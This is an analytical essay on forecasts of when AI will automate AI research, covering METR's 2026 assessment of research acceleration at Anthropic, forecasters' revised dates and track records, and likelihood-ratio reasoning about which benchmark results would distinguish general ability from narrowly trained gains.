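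Staff surveys are an unreliable basis for a forecast. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of an earlier survey and thought it provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of judging one's own speed. If staff always exaggerate their speedup to the same degree, the estimated growth rate is still roughly right, as Lifland and colleagues point out. But if they exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic about the tools, the growth rate is also too high.

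After weighting the three methods, each forecaster gave a range of dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

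The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The dates also vary far more between forecasters than between methods, especially the estimates of how long the wait could be if something goes wrong.

### What changed in November

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

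Besides finding that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

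They reached the new date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

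The last row deserves the least trust because it uses only the small share of runs that happened to match METR's estimate, and the model had just failed to predict that estimate. When the forecasters also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They describe their analysis of why the model failed as highly preliminary.

If overall progress has doubled in speed, researchers must have sped up by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute supplied a third of past progress and still contributes the same amount, methods would have to go from supplying two-thirds to five-thirds to double the total, or 2.5 times as much as before. If compute supplied half, methods would have to improve three times as fast.

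Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates the present uplift at 10. She considers this estimate very uncertain, and she did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

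### A forecast that still depends on a benchmark

The main published measurement behind METR's estimate is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR explains the lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

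The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 matters a great deal because, by Cotra's reasoning, doubling the speed requires 6 to 9 times as much labour, while a speed-up of 1.4 requires only about 2.6 to 3.2 times as much. These figures are before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

The cause of the acceleration is also open to dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of comments that is still updated, gives an alternative explanation. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they weren't good enough then.

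dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with the arrival of the larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support a story of one jump and no lasting acceleration, but that the unreleased models rule it out.

These explanations imply different futures, because a better training method can raise the pace once and leave it there, whereas acceleration caused by AI may lead to more acceleration. But the straight-line forecast in the table gives 2027 even without further acceleration. It assumes that the recent pace will last. It also assumes, and this is harder to verify, that gains on an index of mostly checkable tests will carry over to research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments.

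METR's case may be much stronger than the published part. Its reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration are redacted, and METR says Anthropic described the redactions as protecting information that could help other developers. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment here. METR was at least willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

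Some people accept the assessment but not the new date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and asks whether forecasters should react so strongly to the exact points on the AECI graph. He thinks many of them were belatedly correcting earlier mistakes. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had already moved from late 2029 to November 2027 between January and August, which fits that explanation.

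### The forecasters' record

Short-timeline forecasters can also defend their method by its results. The most detailed test is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities the scenario had predicted were moving at about 65% of the forecast pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75% in July, and the August update gave 70% to 90%.

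The scenario came out in April 2025 and put full coding automation at about the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months and arrive at the end of 2027, and at 75% it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the real date to be later than such a calculation would give, because growth in computing power and staff should slow.

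The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but research uplift was behind the forecast. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central trajectory, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's later audit implies that legitimate scores could hardly exceed 84%, so the flawed test barely allowed the predicted result.

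Other forecasters mostly underestimated progress. Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 looked too low within weeks. The older trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had raised that only slightly to allow for faster growth. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes making the same mistake, with forecasts that often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

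In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on the 80% time horizon. He forecast six hours by the end of 2026, when most forecasters expected three, and in October his forecast seemed on track.

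Todd found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

This record is a good reason to take recent trends seriously, but the errors are not independent, because one mistake can cause several of them. Anyone who expected growth to return to its pre-2024 rate would have underestimated progress on mathematics, programming and time horizons.

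A successful benchmark forecast shows that scores follow a regular path, as the ratings of chess computers did for decades, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures general ability. To be evidence of general ability, scores have to predict something outside the test.

Mathematics provides the best example. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, with Claude models in November 2026, about two months after FrontierMath scores reached 94%. People who had dismissed the benchmark as a collection of puzzles would have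 greatly underestimated how close AI was to such a result.

Revenue is broader evidence, because customers pay for many kinds of work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But customers can find AI worth paying for and still check everything it produces. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so those figures don't yet favor either side. The scored forecasts barely cover judgment or unchecked work, where Naam's comparison suggests that extrapolating from benchmarks is least accurate.

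## Which results would change the forecasters' reading

Short-timeline forecasters predicted many scores well. A correct prediction supports their view of what the scores mean only if the rival view made it less likely. Suppose one explanation of rising scores is that models have a general ability, and the other is that developers buy the gains field by field. After a new result, the odds between the two are

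new odds = old odds × P(result if ability is general) / P(result if gains are bought).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. The probabilities below are only illustrative:

| Result | If ability is general | If gains are bought | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model gains on all the familiar benchmarks | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| It doesn't | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| A new model succeeds in a field nobody trained it for | 0.70 | 0.20 | 78% |
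| It fails | 0.30 | 0.80 | 27% |

In the first row the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.06 to 1, a probability of 51%. A launch table like Gemini 3's, which shows it leading on nineteen benchmarks, is good evidence that the model is strong but barely helps us choose between the explanations. Ten such launches would raise the probability to 63% if they were independent, but they aren't, because a developer that pays for progress in every field this year will probably do so again next year.

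*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* takes a similar approach. It describes a slow path to AGI and a fast one, then lists early signs that would tell them apart. Even the slow path included larger models with more knowledge in 2025 or 2026, so forecasters would have learned little from the arrival of such a model about which path was more likely.

### Results that did change forecasts

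At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could automate all of AI research by the start of 2029. He thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August, nearly saturate SWE-bench Verified, and score 75% to 80% on Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. GPT-5 came out in August with a horizon of a little over two hours, and Greenblatt cut his 25% estimate to about 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

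The first change lowers the odds of full automation by 2029 from 1:3 to 3:17, which implies a likelihood ratio of 0.53. Greenblatt in effect judged the year's results about half as likely if full automation comes by 2029 as if it doesn't. For 2033 the ratio is 0.82.

The probability of the near date fell more because that date left no time to spare. Greenblatt thought AI would first have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. For that to happen by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. Automating research engineering would then probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps three to eighteen months after that. The same results also gave forecasters some encouragement, since steady growth in 2025 made it less likely that progress had hit a ceiling soon after GPT-4.

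One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model more than an impressive one. The evidence reversed in 2026. Greenblatt had expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which would have taken the best models from GPT-5's level to about 15 hours by late November 2026, but METR's figure was roughly a working week. As of March, according to Redwood Research, Greenblatt already put the 50% horizon at between a month and several years for easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas, though much lower at 90% reliability. His probability for the end of 2028 rose to a little under 30%, above where it had started. This quick reversal suggests that a few months of results are a noisy guide, even for a forecaster who updates carefully.

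Greenblatt's August post also described a disagreement with Kokotajlo that data can settle. They disagreed about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially, enough to double about every 85 days, before models could reliably do month-long tasks. Greenblatt, who expected doubling to take twice as long, gave this a 10% to 15% chance and reported that Kokotajlo gave it about 35%. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days, with an interval that includes 85, so the results have moved towards Kokotajlo's view but don't settle the question.

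Other people lengthened their timelines in 2025 because of a result that bears more directly on general ability. Many in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, reasoning models became much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told the podcast's host that this had lengthened his own timeline, because it had almost ruled out one route to very rapid gains. Metaculus's forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over about a year.

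The podcast gave another reason to expect slower progress in 2026. More than two-thirds of the improvement from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, and companies didn't have enough chips to increase thinking time that much again. Progress on METR's tasks sped up instead. The host had allowed for this, noting that companies usually find something else to scale when one method runs out. So the podcast could have been right about weak transfer but wrong about dates, because developers can also make fast progress by training directly on each new kind of task.

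### What forecasters have committed to

Kokotajlo and Lifland have the clearest stated rule for revising their forecasts. They describe the contents of *AI 2027* as "concrete, falsifiable predictions", and they adjust their dates according to how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. At 65% of the predicted pace, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029.

In April the AI Futures Project reminded readers that it had promised to update "in both directions", and it has done so. A few months earlier, its forecasters had moved their dates one to two years later after changing their model to account for AI improvements getting harder to find. That change corrected their own reasoning, while the shift in November followed an outside result, METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before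 2028.

Their rule changes the predicted date but not how they use benchmarks. If models reached a scenario's predicted scores on time but proved useless outside tests, comparing scores would not reveal the failure. The grading of *AI 2027* partly avoids this problem because it also includes revenue and research uplift.

Cotra has said she would look for transfer to messy tasks, but not how much transfer would be enough. She based her March revision on narrower evidence. Opus 4.6 had reliably solved four of METR's longest software tasks, and other agents had written a browser and a compiler. Cotra concluded that after ten more months, agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks. Her conclusion was about software, so whether these abilities would transfer to messy tasks remained an open question.

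Todd's argument about spending implies a deadline of about 2030 for AI to start speeding up its own development, though he hasn't presented it as a test.

### Patterns that would count against them

Five patterns would be much less likely if the forecasters were right. The thresholds here are only examples:

| Pattern | Measurable form |
|---|---|
| Only old tests improve | Successive models gain on a public test but not on a private one of matched difficulty |
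| Judgment stalls | Blind ratings of work that no program can check stay flat for a year while time horizons grow tenfold |
| Real work falls behind | The ratio of test horizons to horizons inside companies keeps growing at both 50% and 80% success |
| Uplift stalls | New models no longer speed people up on a fixed task while the ECI rises 15 points |
| Only paid-for skills improve | Models gain in fields where developers bought training tasks and not in similar fields where they didn't |

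The best models show little sign of the first pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra kept most of their scores on Cognition's harder coding test. But a single comparison shows only how inflated the scores were at that moment. To find out whether the progress is real, researchers would have to give successive models the same private test for several years and keep the questions from leaking.

The evidence on judgment is too thin to settle the second. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose over a year but from a low base, and the models that got better at choosing experiments could usually see a score. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their update that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so this may not become clear soon.

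The third pattern gives critics their best case. If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and OpenAI's internal one doubles every five months, the gap between them grows 1.9-fold in a year. If the internal horizon instead doubles every 19 months, as it does at 80% success, the gap grows 6.5-fold. A year of 6.5-fold growth would seriously damage the claim that benchmarks track useful ability. Naam thinks the data already justify a change of mind, and urges forecasters to stop being "AI theorists" and become "AI empiricists".

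Uplift seems to be rising, judging by METR's fixed-task experiment and its report on Anthropic. About the report, METR acknowledges that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain how to interpret what they saw.

A later stall in uplift would also have more than one possible explanation. Halstead suggested in August that uplift might slow if models' technical skill improved faster than their honesty and judgment, because people would have to spend more time checking the work. In that case, the scores could be accurate and the forecast dates still wrong.

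The last pattern is hard to test for because outsiders don't know which training tasks developers have bought. 80,000 Hours argued in early 2026 that if Opus 4.5 turned out to work well on its own, the reason would be that Anthropic had trained it for such work, rather than a general benefit of reasoning. That may be true, but nobody can check it without Anthropic's records.

### Burnham's test

Burnham has proposed a way round this problem. Researchers would find an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual, give it to many models, and see whether the scores correlate with the general dimension behind the other benchmarks. Models that do well on other benchmarks should also do well on this one in the "deep" world. In the "contingent" world, where developers work on each skill separately, a model's general score should be a poor predictor of its score on a skill that nobody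 worked on.

Epoch AI explains that this test is difficult to run because nobody outside the AI companies knows what is unusual for a model. A game that looks strange to people may resemble thousands of exercises in the training data. An apparent success in an untrained field could then be a success in a trained one. If so, the likelihood ratio of 3.5 in the opening example would shrink towards 1.

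Burnham also suspects a selection effect, in which tests that the best models do badly on attract more attention. If researchers tried twenty unusual tests and people heard mainly about the five with poor results, general ability would look weaker than it is. Researchers could reduce this effect by choosing the tests in advance and publishing every result.

The small number of models also limits what the test can show. Suppose 20 models take the new test and the correlation with their general scores is 0.6. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, which is too wide to tell a weak relationship from a strong one. Adding old models would narrow the interval but bring back the problem that later models are better at almost everything. The test works best on models of similar age, but few developers release strong models at about the same time.

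The puzzles from Epoch AI's secret game come closest to what Burnham describes, but they cover only one game. Developers may also make the test harder to run each year by training on more kinds of work. Burnham quotes Steve Newman, who asks how far they can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning covering them in training. If training covered nearly everything, researchers would have no unusual skill left to test, and forecasters would have less reason to care which world they were in.

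### What sceptics said they would accept

Some sceptics have said in advance which results would count against their view. In spring 2025, a sceptic who expected no superhuman AI engineers before 2030 debated online with a forecaster who gave even odds of superhuman coders by mid-2028. The sceptic predicted that time horizons would not grow sixteenfold in two years, and said that a continuing METR trend would be a reason to worry that AGI was near. The forecaster agreed that his own timelines would lengthen significantly if horizons fell behind the trend. The longest measured horizon was then about an hour, so sixteenfold growth meant about 16 hours, which models passed well before the two years were up.

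Another participant did not treat the trend as decisive. He could easily imagine a model beating METR's eight-hour tests within 21 months, but predicted that nobody would be able to use it in place of a software engineer and reliably get a day's work out of it. Both parts have held up so far. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and in October OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of their four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. His prediction deserves more credit than a general doubt about benchmarks because he specified where models would succeed and where they would still fail.

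The other result sceptics often asked for was original insight. One wrote in 2025 that seeing language models produce novel insights was the main thing that would change his mind. The mathematical proofs of 2026 meet that condition about as well as any result could, unless he meant insights in every field.

Some conditions are much harder to score. When asked to name something specific that language models wouldn't soon be able to do, another sceptic said they would have to understand things deeply enough to find new analogies and rethink an idea in light of new claims. He expected people to reply with trivial examples. That may fairly describe what models lack, but two judges could read the same transcript and disagree about whether it showed that understanding.

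People who study AI's economic effects tend to ask for results in the workplace. One sceptic, who predicted in 2025 that AGI would still not be imminent at the start of 2030, wanted to see AI replace people in several kinds of job for which nobody can write step-by-step instructions. AI has not yet had a large effect on employment, so that condition remains unmet. A similar test, implied by Naam's argument, is whether horizons inside companies start growing as fast as those on benchmarks. Kapoor's concern with reliability suggests that he would want agents to succeed consistently on open-ended work, though he has not named a threshold.

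METR's report on Anthropic also counts against some economists' expectation that computing power for experiments would limit research so tightly that extra labour would barely help. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the report rules out the strong form of this view, because progress roughly doubled in speed even though growth in computing power had not accelerated. Davidson therefore updated strongly towards early automation of AI research. The update towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after automation, was only moderate, because shortages of computing power could still slow progress later.

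### Whether each side can explain away any result

Each side accuses the other of holding a view that no result could refute. The sceptic who asked to see AI replace people at work complained that a theory of sudden takeoff fits almost any present level of ability, and that people had made the same argument before ChatGPT and even before AlphaGo. Believers reply that sceptics cite a hard benchmark while models fail it and call it a poor test once models pass.

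That sceptic had pointed to near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve, but said that even a perfect score would not show that a system was AGI. Treating the two results differently can be fair, because a test can be much better at ruling an ability out than at confirming it. In the opening example, failure on the familiar benchmarks lowers the probability from 50% to 33%, while success raises it only to 51%. But anyone who lowers their estimate after a failure must be willing to raise it, at least slightly, after a success. The sceptic did accept that a high score would show incremental progress.

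Excuses for particular results are often testable. If a model failed because of a poor set-up, the same model should succeed with a better one, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. If a model passed because its developer had trained it narrowly for the test, its score should fall on a new version of the test, as several models' scores did. If GPT-5 disappointed because OpenAI had aimed for a cheap model, a more expensive one should soon have beaten the trend. An excuse is a problem when the person offering it won't say what else would follow from it.

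Davidson makes a related point about the acceleration at Anthropic. Anyone who doubts that AI labour caused it must conclude that AI research has become easier in some other way, for example because reinforcement learning works so well. That conclusion also supports expecting faster progress, though less strongly.

Two people can respond correctly to the same result and still disagree, so continued disagreement is not proof of bad faith. If both accept a likelihood ratio of 3.5 for success in an untrained field, a person who starts at 10% should move to 28%, and a person who starts at 90% should move to 97%.

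A bad result is harder to explain away when a forecast has a date. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, now only months away. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt made this prediction more precise and explained why he was sceptical of it.

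The AI Futures Project's new forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it couldn't be scored if there were a pause. Its definition of a superhuman AI researcher is also hard to measure, because it depends on a choice no company is likely to face, between AI alone and the best human team. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecasters give this milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gives it 10%. Someone who had trusted the two equally should put only 31% on the forecasters' view if 2027 ended without the milestone or a slowdown, and 86% if the milestone arrived by then.
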